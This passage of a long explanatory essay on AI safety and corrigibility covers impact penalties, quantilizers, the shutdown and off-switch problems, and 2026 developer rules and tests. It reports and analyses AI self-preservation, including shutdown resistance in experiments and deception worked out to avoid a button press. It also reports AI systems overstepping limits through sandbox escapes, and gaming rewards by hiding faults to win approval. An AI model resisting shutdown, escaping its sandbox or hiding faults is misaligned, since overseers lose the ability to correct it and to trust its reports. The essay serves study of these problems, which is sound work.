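Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|.

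The agent then maximizes

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*),

where Scale(*s*) is typically the sum of the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅), and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose that two auxiliary goals are worth 10 each if the agent does nothing, and that an action would reduce one of them to 4. The penalty is 6 and the scale is 20. With λ = 0.67, the default in the experiments, the agent loses about 0.2 from its reward for that action.

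The formula counts gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that avoids being shut down becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and Turner and colleagues want to penalize that. The formula also makes a new comparison with doing nothing at each step. If the agent instead had to keep the world as it would have been without it, a robot told to rescue a vase from the rubbish might collect its reward and then throw the vase away, since the vase would have been thrown away without the robot.

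Turner and colleagues tested the method in five tiny grid worlds, where an agent had to do a simple job without side effects such as jamming a crate into a corner or bumping into a person. They chose the auxiliary goals at random rather than designing them to describe these side effects, yet as few as five goals were enough to make the agent behave carefully. An agent using the simplest version of the method still disabled its own off-switch, because doing so barely changed the penalty in that step. Turner and colleagues suggest having the agent predict several steps ahead to catch such delayed effects.

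Such a penalty is hard to use on a large project because the project is meant to have large effects. A power plant uses land, money and river water, and changes what everyone connected to it can do. Suppose the whole project is treated as one action with a reward of 1, and even the best possible plant changes the auxiliary values by 40% of the scale. If λ is above 2.5, the penalty is larger than the reward and the system builds nothing. If λ is below 2.5, a side effect that changes the values by a further 1% adds less than 0.025 to the penalty, so the system will accept it whenever doing so improves the rest of the score by 0.025 or more. Poisoning a well could easily be such a side effect, since most randomly chosen goals have nothing to do with the well.

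A small version of this problem appeared in the grid worlds. Reaching the goal ended the episode and left the agent unable to pursue any auxiliary goal, so the penalty for finishing equalled the scale it was divided by. With the penalty weighted by λ, the net reward for finishing was 1 − λ, and when λ was above 1 the agent never finished. Arbital's *Limited AGI* treats this as part of the method, because an impact penalty that works makes the AI unwilling to carry out larger-scale plans.

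An operator could exempt the plant's intended effects from the penalty, but would first have to list them, and the list could be as incomplete as the original order. Choosing the penalty's weight, λ, is easier. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) extends the method to language-model agents, with λ adjusted automatically according to how often things go wrong.

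### Choosing a good plan instead of the best one

In the power plant example, the danger grew as the system searched harder for a low price. Mild optimization means having the system search less hard. Telling it to accept any plan that scores above some threshold isn't enough, because it could pass the threshold by building a second system that maximizes the score.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more exact version in 2015, the quantilizer. It starts from a trusted distribution of plans, such as those human engineers might draw up, each weighted by how likely they are to propose it. It ranks these plans by the stated objective and picks one at random from the best fraction *q*, such as the top tenth (*q* = 0.1). Human engineers don't usually hand a project over to a maximizer, so a quantilizer is unlikely to choose that plan.

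This procedure limits the harm from requirements that nobody wrote down. Let *c*(*a*) ≥ 0 be the hidden cost of plan *a*. The quantilizer chooses a plan in the top fraction with probability γ(*a*)/*q* and any other plan with probability zero, apart from ties at the cutoff. Its expected hidden cost is therefore

Σ_top [γ(*a*)/*q*] × *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ_all γ(*a*) × *c*(*a*).

The sum on the right is the expected cost of taking a trusted plan at random. The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/*q* times as high, or ten times for *q* = 0.1 and 100 times for *q* = 0.01, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports. This limit holds even if the operator does not know what the hidden costs are. If human engineers forget backup cooling in one design out of 100,000, a system that always takes the cheapest design may choose such a design every time. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 will choose one with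 a probability of at most 1 in 1,000.

But the protection weakens as the task gets harder. Suppose the company wants a plant far beyond what human engineers can design, and only one trusted plan in a million would succeed. With *q* = 0.01, a plan drawn from the top 1% succeeds at most one time in 10,000. For a good chance of success, the company must set *q* close to one in a million, and the quantilizer's expected hidden cost may then be a million times that of a trusted plan. The bound on the probability of the missing generators becomes a million divided by 100,000, or 10, which guarantees nothing because no probability can exceed 1. Even a flaw that affects one trusted plan in ten million could appear in one selected plan in ten.

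This is the worst case, in which all the dangerous plans rank near the top. Many real selections would turn out better. In the power plant example, however, the dangerous plans probably would rank near the top, because leaving out a safety system makes a design cheaper.

A quantilizer's limit on expected harm weakens when a project is split into separate choices. If a quantilizer with *q* = 1/8 chooses two parts together as one plan, the expected hidden harm rises at most eightfold. If it chooses each part separately, the harm can rise 64-fold, because it may come from the combination, such as a valve and a pump that are each sound but fail together. With ten separate choices, it can rise more than a billionfold. The company could avoid this by having the quantilizer choose whole plans, but then it would need a trusted distribution over designs for complete power plants.

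In *when to use quantilization* (2019), Ryan Carey, another AI safety researcher, examined which problems suit the method. Quantilizing gives the best available guarantee when unstated considerations can only make a plan worse and the trusted plans seldom contain the harms that people forgot to mention. The guarantee fails if unstated considerations can also make a plan much better, because hidden benefits may offset the hidden harms in people's ordinary plans, and a quantilizer can keep the harms but lose the benefits. In that case, only direct imitation of people is still safe in theory, and Carey notes that imitation can at most do human work faster. He thought it an open question whether any important real task met the conditions for the guarantee.

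### Asking the operator or predicting the answer

An impact penalty or a quantilizer can limit the damage from a missing requirement, but neither supplies the requirement. The operator could sometimes supply it. In a long exchange with Yudkowsky about how useful it is to ask the operator, Christiano described an altered genie that predicts most of the operator's answers and seldom asks for them.

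Christiano does not see how a system could carry out an order well unless it could already predict what its user would regard as harm, and a system that can do that can answer most of its own questions. Asking instead can take longer than people expect. If a power station involves 20,000 decisions and each takes a person five minutes, answering them all would take someone about ten months of full-time work. Taking advice from other AI systems multiplies the work. If one decision needs five advisers, and each adviser must consult five others before replying, three levels of advisers require 155 consultations. Christiano warns that this effort can grow exponentially.

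Christiano's weak claim is that the altered version of a safe genie can cause a catastrophe only by predicting wrongly. His strong claim is that, if the operator behaves sensibly, the prediction would also have to seem obviously and badly wrong. He set aside one possible exception, in which the AI comes to believe that it is in a simulation where something hostile is about to replace the operator.

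Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepted the weak claim, although he expected that the systems people would want to build could not predict reliably at the most critical moments. He also noted that operators might answer differently if they had not actually seen the previous 99 questions. Against the strong claim, he argued that a prediction can be absurd to a person and still be reasonable given what the system has observed. For example, if only the person can see into ten barrels and has reported red balls in the first nine, the system predicts red for the tenth, even if it is full of white ones. Similarly, a system that has watched an operator take the cheapest option in nine design choices might predict the same for the tenth, even if that choice is about backup cooling and the operator would find the cheapest option absurd.

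Small errors in prediction can also add up. Suppose that in any one round of instructions there is a 1% chance that the operator will say, "Wait, what happens if the grid fails?" A prediction that the operator won't ask is right 99% of the time. But over 100 rounds a real operator would ask at least once with probability

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63,

while a system that always predicts the likeliest response would never hear the question. It could instead draw its predictions at random in proportion to their probability, which would bring the question back at the right rate. That would work only if the system had learned that the operator might ask it.

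Consulting a real person does not remove the danger of mistaken approval that worries Yudkowsky. Suppose one plan in 100 is harmful and a reviewer wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. If plans arrive at random, only one in a million is both harmful and approved, but a search through a billion plans would find about a thousand such plans. If one of these looks better to the reviewer than every sound plan, a system that selects for approval will submit it.

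Christiano agrees that something may go wrong if a system optimizes its plans to avoid objections, and says a system should never do this. In his design, the system predicts what instruction a person would give and then carries it out. Yudkowsky expects that if someone wrote out such a design in full, he would find a part of it that searched for ways to win mistaken approval. Nobody has written one out in enough detail to settle this. Developers train current models partly on whether people or automated graders approve of the results, which can encourage reward-seeking, in which a system acts to score well even when its operator wants something else. Keeping a system from optimizing its plans for approval, as Christiano's design requires, would therefore take deliberate effort.

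### Specifying software through small decisions

The operator can also answer many narrow questions before the work starts, and the system can infer the rest. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested this on people who want a website but can't write a professional specification for one. Their system turns a vague request, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform", into a tree of topics under five headings: product overview, core functions, non-functional requirements such as speed and security, business rules, and user experience.

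At each end point of the tree, the system asks the user to choose or rank a few options, or to reply "don't care" or "don't know". It adds a summary of the preference to a running record and uses it to revise the rest of the tree, so an early answer can change later questions. When the system has covered every topic, a model writes the full requirements document from the record.

Zhou and colleagues needed to know what the user really wanted in order to score the result. They worked backwards from existing websites, using a language model to write a requirements document for each, and treated that document as the user's hidden intention. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, played a non-expert who had that intention. The score is the share of the hidden requirements that the final document satisfies, as judged by a third model. Averaged over 37 test cases, the scores were:

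| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Free-form conversation | Tree of small decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The 54% improvement that Zhou and colleagues highlight is Gemini's gain over free-form conversation, which had made Gemini's documents worse than when it asked no questions. Compared with the coding tool that asked no questions, the gain was 39% for GPT-5, 19% for Gemini and less than 4% for Claude. The form of the questions evidently matters, since ordinary conversation also hurt Claude's results. Even the best document missed a third of what the user wanted.

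The advantage carried over to finished websites. When Claude Opus 4.5 built sites from the two kinds of document, a model judge gave them an average score of 0.338 with no questions and 0.656 with the tree. Zhou and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, with a penalty for each "don't care" as the only feedback. When GPT-5 wrote the documents, this training raised the score slightly, from 0.616 to 0.629. Adding feedback from an expert evaluator raised it to 0.659. The trained model also needed fewer questions.

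Nearly all of these users were simulated. On a sample of 272 questions, DeepSeek-R1 agreed with human annotators 68% of the time, close to the 72% at which the annotators agreed with one another. The only real user was a non-expert whom Zhou and colleagues hired to work through ten cases using requirements they supplied. The scores rose as this person answered more questions, but one person is too few to show how well the method works for others. Zhou and colleagues warn that the system may build on an early misunderstanding and settle firmly on the wrong objective, and they do not intend the method for safety-critical work.

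The simulated user also had a complete intention from the start, so the experiment measures how well a system draws out requirements that already exist. The power company's problem was that nobody had thought about the grid failing. A system that knows more about reactors than the company's engineers might well think to ask about it, and in this respect greater capability makes a project easier to specify. But the operator has to be able to judge the answer. When the system asked the hired user three questions about a tool for monitoring website speed, the user accepted the recommended option for two.

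## Why might a more capable system stop doing as it is told?

Even a complete specification is of little use if the system does not follow it. Long before any AI system could run a large project, theorists argued that a capable one would by default resist correction by its operator. Their argument combines logical steps with predictions about how training affects a system, and evidence on those predictions has only recently begun to appear.

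### Goals that help with any project

If a system's only goal were to finish a power station, staying switched on and gathering resources would be instrumental goals, because they help with almost any goal. The system would also have a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, since it would not finish the station if it no longer had that goal. None of this requires a survival instinct. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it could not then fetch the coffee.

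Stephen Omohundro, another computer scientist, described such instrumental goals in 2008. Bostrom's list, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) reproduces, has five: preserving oneself, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. Bostrom concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue these, whatever their final goals.

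Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that a system will not necessarily disobey just because disobeying would be useful for its goals. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Similarly, resisting shutdown might help a system finish building a power station, but it might still not resist if it cared enough about following orders. Anyone who predicts disobedience has to show that the system's other goals are too weak to prevent it.

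Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of Bostrom's claim. He models agents whose final goals are random and finds some truth in the idea that power is useful to most of them. But we often can't tell which option gives an agent the most power without knowing what it wants. For example, one builder might gain more from a larger budget, and another from more control over the design. The theory is better at predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, because that would serve almost any goal. Today's coding agents rarely have such an option, but a system that could override everyone else on a project might.

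*The Veto Variable* cites a philosopher who puts the odds that an agent acts to preserve itself at no better than even. That may be fair for an agent that could have any goal. But an operator knows more about the system's goal, and if that goal is only to finish a project, shutting down early would nearly always set it back.

### Does obedience carry over as far as skill?

Developers can try to train a system to obey despite these incentives. Soares expects such training to fail just as the system becomes most useful. He imagines a company whose systems follow instructions in many games and simulations. They let designated operators remove them from a game, don't strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, and answer moral questions well. The company decides that alignment is easy. Then one system becomes good at things far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering. Its skills carry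 over to the new situations but its obedience doesn't, which Soares calls a "sharp left turn".

His explanation is that many different tasks push a system toward the same skill at thinking accurately, because the same logic underlies them all. Nothing comparable pushes it toward the goals its developers intended, since accurate thinking is useful for any goal. Obedience also gets in the way of other goals, so a system that gets better at overcoming obstacles may come to treat its own habit of deferring as one.

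Soares compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and hunger and sexual desire helped them do that. When people became clever enough to understand reproduction, they invented condoms instead of trying to have as many descendants as possible.

One reader of this argument granted that accurate thinking and the persistent pursuit of goals might share a deep structure, but questioned how soon the first would lead to the second. Matter and energy are equivalent, yet people who can release enormous amounts of energy cannot make useful amounts of matter from it. Similarly, a system might become superhuman at science well before it pursued its goals consistently enough to resist an operator. If so, people could get a lot of engineering done before it began to resist.

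In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) also considers generalization the fundamental difficulty, and distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. A system has goal alignment if it tries to accomplish the goal it is given, which includes working out what people mean and knowing whose instructions take priority. It has value alignment if it holds to a set of high-level principles and acts reasonably when its goals are unclear or conflict, or when its situation is unfamiliar or hostile.

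On a power station project, a system with goal alignment tries to build the plant the company ordered. Value alignment matters when two managers give incompatible orders, or when the system finds a danger that no instruction covers. Pachocki considers value alignment more important in the long run. Yudkowsky, by contrast, prefers a system that takes orders and needs to learn fewer values. But unclear and conflicting orders are so common on large projects that even such a system would need some value alignment.

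Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but he worries that alignment may not improve fast enough to stay ahead of general intelligence. He does not predict that a system will suddenly stop obeying, but if alignment falls behind, operators could still face the problem Soares describes.

### Writing obedience into a goal

If obedience conflicts with a system's goal, developers could try to make obedience part of the goal. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out what this would require. A corrigible system must accept correction and shutdown, and must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and make sure any new systems it builds are corrigible too.

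"Corrigibility" rejects adding a penalty for deception, because a system with a reason to deceive would look for ways to do so that the penalty did not cover. The paper instead aims for a system that never has a reason to deceive. To see whether this is possible, it studies the simplest case, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent has a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, and it picks the action with the highest expected number.

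Suppose that finishing the power station is worth 10 to the system, and that there is an even chance that the operator will press the button. At a cost of 1, the system can mislead the operator and cut that chance to 10%. Let *c* be the payoff for shutting down when asked. Then

honest work gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*c* = 5 + 0.5*c*,

deception gives 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c* = 8.1 + 0.1*c*.

Deception is the better choice whenever *c* is below 7.75. Raising *c* too far creates the opposite problem. If the system can give up 1 to provoke the operator and raise the chance of a press to 90%, it gets 0.9 + 0.9*c*, which beats honest work whenever *c* is above 10.25. It might then do deliberate harm to get someone to press the button. The designer must therefore set *c* between 7.75 and 10.25. The less the system has to give up to manipulate people, the narrower this range gets, until only a payoff of exactly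 10 is safe. A more capable system can presumably manipulate people while giving up less, so its designers have less room for error.

The right payoff also changes during the project. If the system wins a large grant and now expects 14 from finishing, a payoff of 10 gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. Stuart Armstrong, one of the co-authors, had proposed a correction called utility indifference, which adjusts the payoff continually. Let *U*ₙ be the value of the project, *U*ₛ the value of shutting down properly, and *a* the system's action before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button. If nobody presses it, the system receives *U*ₙ. If someone does, it receives *U*ₛ + *f*(*a*), where

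*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | not pressed, *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | pressed, *a*].

The two cases are now always worth the same on average, so the system won't use any resources to make a button press more or less likely. It also shuts down when someone presses the button. But Soares and colleagues found that until then it behaves as though nobody will ever press it, which causes two failures.

Suppose the system is writing software to control the heavy machinery on a building site. With a little extra work, it could make the machines stop safely when the operator presses the button. The system will not do even the slightest extra work for this, because *f* compensates it for any loss of value in the shutdown case. As a result, the machines may fail to stop safely when the operator presses the button, even though the system itself obeys.

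The other failure is that a system can have a reason to cause its own shutdown, because it counts only the cases in which its shutdown button stays unpressed. Suppose the project is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. A system that only watches the coin expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, it expects 10. A system like this might arrange to be shut down whenever a survey finds soft ground, and plan as though soft ground had become impossible.

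Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all their requirements. They also pointed out that "shut down" has no obvious meaning for a system that is halfway through constructing a building. The system may endanger people nearby if it stops controlling its machines at once, but if it has to dismantle what it has built, parts of it must keep running for days.

A later theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley made the difficulty more general. It shows that an agent meeting six conditions will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press. One condition is that the agent cares about results and not about whether it tampered with the button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that a request to stop can change what an agent prefers. His dog would rather eat something disgusting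 from the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is evidence that something has gone wrong, and an agent that respects people's wishes will care whether it defies the request. Thornley's result therefore leaves open whether real systems will care about such requests.

Other researchers have changed the agent's preferences instead of its payoffs. Cullen and colleagues, building on Thornley's work, trained agents in small grid worlds to have no preference between a longer run and a shorter one. The agents still collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length of run. Thorstad thinks such agents give up too much. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or press a button that delays its shutdown and collect ten. An ordinary agent presses the button, but one that is neutral about length chooses at random and averages 5.5 coins, and it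 loses more as the longer run becomes more valuable. This could be a serious handicap on a project that takes years.

### The off-switch game

Another approach is based on Thorstad's point that a request carries information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that wants whatever its human wants but is not certain what that is. The robot can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

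Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Its expected values are

acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2,

switching off: 0,

deferring to a faultless human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

If a robot defers to a human who never misjudges a plan, the human allows good plans and stops bad ones, so the robot gets the gain without the loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad. The robot has no reason to disable its off-switch, because the human presses it only when the plan is bad.

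People make mistakes, though, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues would not want a self-driving car to offer its off-switch to a toddler travelling alone. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a formula for any rate of error. If the plan is good with probability *p*, a good plan gains *g*, a bad one loses *l*, and the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e* in either case, then

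deferring gives *p*(1 − *e*)*g* − (1 − *p*)*el*.

Now suppose that the robot is 99% sure of the plan and that the human errs 5% of the time. Acting gives 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7. Deferring gives 0.99 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.05 × 20, or about 9.4, so the robot does better by ignoring the human.

| Robot's confidence in the plan | Acting | Deferring, no human errors | Deferring, 5% human errors | Error rate above which deferring is no longer best |
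|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 5.3 | 43% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 2% |

A robot that is uncertain will defer even to a very unreliable supervisor, but once it is confident it will stop deferring even to a fairly good one. If the confidence is justified, this benefits the human, since the robot's only goal is to get what the human wants and deferring would have lowered the average payoff by 0.3. But suppose the robot is 99% sure of a plan that really has a 60% chance of being good. It goes ahead and gets −2 on average, when deferring would have given 5.3. If more than about one in 25 of its confident judgments are this overconfident, the human would do better with a robot that always deferred. An operator therefore needs to know how often the system is right when it is nearly certain, which only testing can establish.

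Superhuman ability makes this worse, because the operator's error rate *e* rises as the work gets further beyond what the operator can judge. At 50%, the operator's decision is as uninformative as a coin toss, so deferring can't beat the better of the other two options. A system that wants what its operator wants can therefore lose its reason to defer just by becoming much better at the job.

Even a perfectly rational operator may not know what the system knows. Suppose only the system can tell which of its plans are good. With the first set of numbers, the average plan is worth −2, so the operator would stop them all. Both do best if the system carries out the good plans without waiting for permission. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that private information can give a system a reason to avoid shutdown even when it shares the human's payoffs, and that some obvious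 remedies make the problem worse.

Making a system less certain can also make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants produces less value, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from, as it would on a large project. They also assume that the off-switch is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. If it had others, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed elsewhere and then decide for itself.

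The system must also be uncertain about its goal, not only about how to achieve it. Soares and colleagues give the example of a system whose goal is to maximize people's inner satisfaction. It may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it will watch people's reactions to find out. But it will still resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people, because it has no doubt about the goal. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the two approaches in a system that is uncertain about what people want and leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked.

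### Do limited tasks avoid the problem?

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks the classic argument describes a kind of system nobody needs to build. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he accepts that a system persistently pursuing an unbounded goal would tend to gather resources and preserve itself. But he attributes this to how people design systems and tasks, not to high capability. A task with a deadline and a budget is not open-ended, and doing it well means using fewer resources. Natural intelligence evolved under pressure to survive, whereas developers train models to perform tasks, and the model's own survival is not part of the objective. Drexler would have superhuman systems draft plans, criticize them and carry out bounded tasks, while people choose among the plans.

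A limited task still leaves some incentive to avoid interruption. A system that wants to finish a drawing by Friday has a reason not to shut down on Thursday. But the incentive shrinks with the task. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance each day that the operator will call a halt. A system with a one-hour task faces a one in 24,000 chance of interruption and would gain almost nothing from disabling its off-switch. A system whose goal is to finish a two-year project faces a chance of

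1 − 0.999^730 ≈ 0.52,

so it could roughly double its chance of finishing. Drexler's case is therefore strong for short assignments and weaker for a system that has to see a whole power station through to completion.

Drexler also assumes that people can get superhuman ability without a system that pursues its own goals. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, debated this with Yudkowsky in 2021. Ngo thought that a system trained to prove theorems could become far better at it than any human without having goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can build a system that is very good at driving red cars but unable to drive blue ones. Developers might train it to refuse blue cars, but it would still have the ability to drive them. He thinks that deep scientific reasoning and the pursuit of real-world outcomes are related in the same way, and that people who don't see what the two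 have in common will overestimate how far they can develop one without the other.

Yudkowsky conceded that a system might use wide memory and deep search, without this kind of reasoning, to prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach. He also said he had had little success explaining what science and the pursuit of outcomes have in common, which makes his claim hard to check. Even a system that could plan its own escape might not want to escape.

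Later systems have not settled the question. Pachocki writes that reasoning models now operate computers and carry out research projects, and that some future agents will pursue objectives of their own. But developers deliberately trained these models to achieve difficult goals, so the models' success does not show whether another kind of training could have produced the same ability. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* takes the concern seriously but finds it less worrying than Yudkowsky and Soares do, especially for systems of intermediate capability. It argues that developers need only get such systems to follow instructions safely, not give them long-term goals that would be safe to pursue with unlimited effort.

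### How reliably does training shape motives?

In 2023, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope, who then put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5%, published a reply to Yudkowsky arguing that the comparison with evolution is mistaken. Natural selection acted on genes, which shape how people learn, and had little direct influence on what any person learned. Developers act directly on what a model learns. Pope also argues that people in the ancestral environment and people today are separate learners raised in different surroundings, so comparing them is like comparing two systems trained on different data, not like training one system and then watching it in a new situation. Finally, a model is exposed to the concept of human values during training, while early humans had no concept of genetic fitness that selection could have made them care about.

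Pope explains the taste for ice cream in the same way. People learn to want it only because eating it activates the brain's reward circuits. He therefore advises developers not to reward AI systems for bad actions, though he admits this is not easy. He also expects new methods for making models more capable to keep working with existing alignment methods, as they mostly have so far. And he doubts that training a system to do something makes it want that thing. The human brain constantly predicts what the eyes will see next, for example, but people don't sit in dark rooms to make the predictions easier.

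Thorstad also finds the standard examples of misdirected goals unconvincing, because most come from very simple systems. One agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad told GPT-4o, by then an old model, that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This would not reassure Soares, who thinks a capable system will understand what people want and that the difficulty lies in getting it to act on that understanding. A model's answer about a hypothetical project is weak evidence of what it would do several months into a real one.

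Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assume that training gives no information about behaviour in new situations, and so treat every goal that fits the training data as equally likely. For every such goal that favours shutdown in a new situation, they can construct many others that favour carrying on, so they conclude that shutdown is unlikely. Thorstad objects that, by the same reasoning, someone who had learned not to steal garden snakes would be no more likely to leave an albino snake alone than to steal it. He is right that current models generalize far better than this. But Soares's argument requires only the weaker assumption that obedience generalizes less far than skill.

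Pachocki's account of current methods gives Pope's critics better evidence. Developers mainly use two approaches. In one, a grader, usually another AI system, rewards a model for following written principles. This works well in typical cases, but depends on how many situations the training covers. In an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were outside their task and against the spirit of their training. The other approach strengthens good behaviour the model has already picked up from human writing. It can fail when developers then train the model on very hard objectives, because the model may learn to distort its apparently well-meaning reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

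These weaknesses make Pope's advice hard to follow on a large project. A grader has to recognize a bad action to avoid rewarding it, and that becomes less likely as the work goes beyond what people and other AI systems can check. If a system hides a fault in a reactor design and receives a high score, it learns that hiding faults leads to high scores. Even if Pope is right that training acts directly on motives, that is little reassurance when the rewards are wrong.

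Experiments could test how far obedience generalizes compared with skill, and how strongly training on long tasks encourages systems to avoid interruption. Developers could train versions of a model on progressively longer and harder projects, then measure how well each carries out unfamiliar work and how often it accepts an unwelcome order to stop. The results would favour Pope if obedience kept up with skill, and Soares if it fell behind. Some models have already resisted shutdown in experiments, although Thorstad notes that the best-known tests involved no significant harm and that clearer instructions removed most of the resistance. Pachocki does not expect a satisfactory theory of generalization soon, at least without help from more powerful AI, so for now developers have to rely on such measurements. They would have to repeat the measurements with each more capable model, and in situations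 where the model did not believe anyone was watching.

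## How well do today's strongest systems keep to instructions on long tasks?

The largest AI developers publish rules for how their models should follow instructions, and these rules cover most of what an operator would want. Tests and incidents in 2026 show that strong models still break the rules, usually to finish a task or score well and rarely to pursue goals of their own. Some new models break them far less often than the models they replaced, but they also suspect more often that they are being tested.

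### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 that puts human oversight ahead of being helpful. Claude may object to an order or refuse work it considers seriously wrong, but it must not lie, sabotage the work or resist being stopped. On a bridge project, a system that followed these rules might decline to continue, but it would not divert the steel to a project it considered more worthwhile.

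Anthropic accepts that waiting for answers takes a lot of time on a long job. It wants Claude to keep working in the meantime, prefer choices that people can reverse, and pause for confirmation just before a destructive step. When Claude runs into an obstacle, such as a failed test or a denied permission, it should report that it can't do the task as specified rather than get around a safeguard. Anthropic also warns Claude not to be too quick to conclude that a situation is unreal or that a rule doesn't apply.

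OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from the company that builds a product on the model, then the user's. Since September 2025 it has also covered agents that work alone for long periods. Such an agent needs an agreed "scope of autonomy", which sets out the subgoals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause, the data it may use, and when it must pause or shut down. It must keep to this scope until someone with authority changes it, and must not treat staying switched on or gathering resources as goals in themselves. This is close to Yudkowsky's idea of task-directed AI, but a written scope can have the same gaps as any other specification.

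Microsoft released a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September. The 37-page draft should guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft is still collecting comments on the draft (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*) and has not yet trained a model on it, so there is no evidence of how well it works.

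All three companies want a model to stop when told to, and Anthropic and Microsoft explicitly prefer an unfinished task to a broken rule. Rules about when to ask are harder to write, because no document can list in advance every decision that deserves a question, so the model has to judge. The first two rules are easier to test, because a tester can order a model to stop or give it a task that it can't finish without breaking a rule.

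### Orders to stop

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. They gave each model a few simple maths problems and told it partway through that its computer was about to shut down. Several models, including xAI's Grok 4, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown to finish the problems.

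How often models interfered with the shutdown depended heavily on the model and on how clearly its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. In the worst case, a model interfered 97% of the time despite explicit instructions not to. Models were also less likely to obey when the order was in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's request) than in the request itself. This is inconvenient for operators, who would normally put a permanent rule about stopping in the system prompt.

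Drexler argues that short tasks give a system little reason to avoid interruption, because interruption is unlikely while they run. This result is consistent with his argument. Although the problems took only minutes, the models knew that they were about to be interrupted, and a system that cares about finishing has a reason to resist a shutdown it knows is coming, however small the task is.

All of these models are now at least a year old, and stopping would only have left a few maths problems unanswered. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often a current model would resist an order to stop in the middle of a long project. It does show that ordinary training to complete tasks can lead a model to resist, even when nobody has given it a long-term goal.

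### Breaking a rule to finish the job

In another kind of test, Anthropic puts a model in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and deliberately weakens the sandbox so that the model can reach credentials and files it is not supposed to use. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, used something from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The rate was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, which came out in June. Anthropic rates the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low.

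*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is also better than its predecessor at finding security flaws. Anthropic therefore made the model break this rule less often while improving a closely related skill. This is some evidence against Soares's prediction that obedience falls behind as skill grows, although his prediction concerns systems much more capable than this one.

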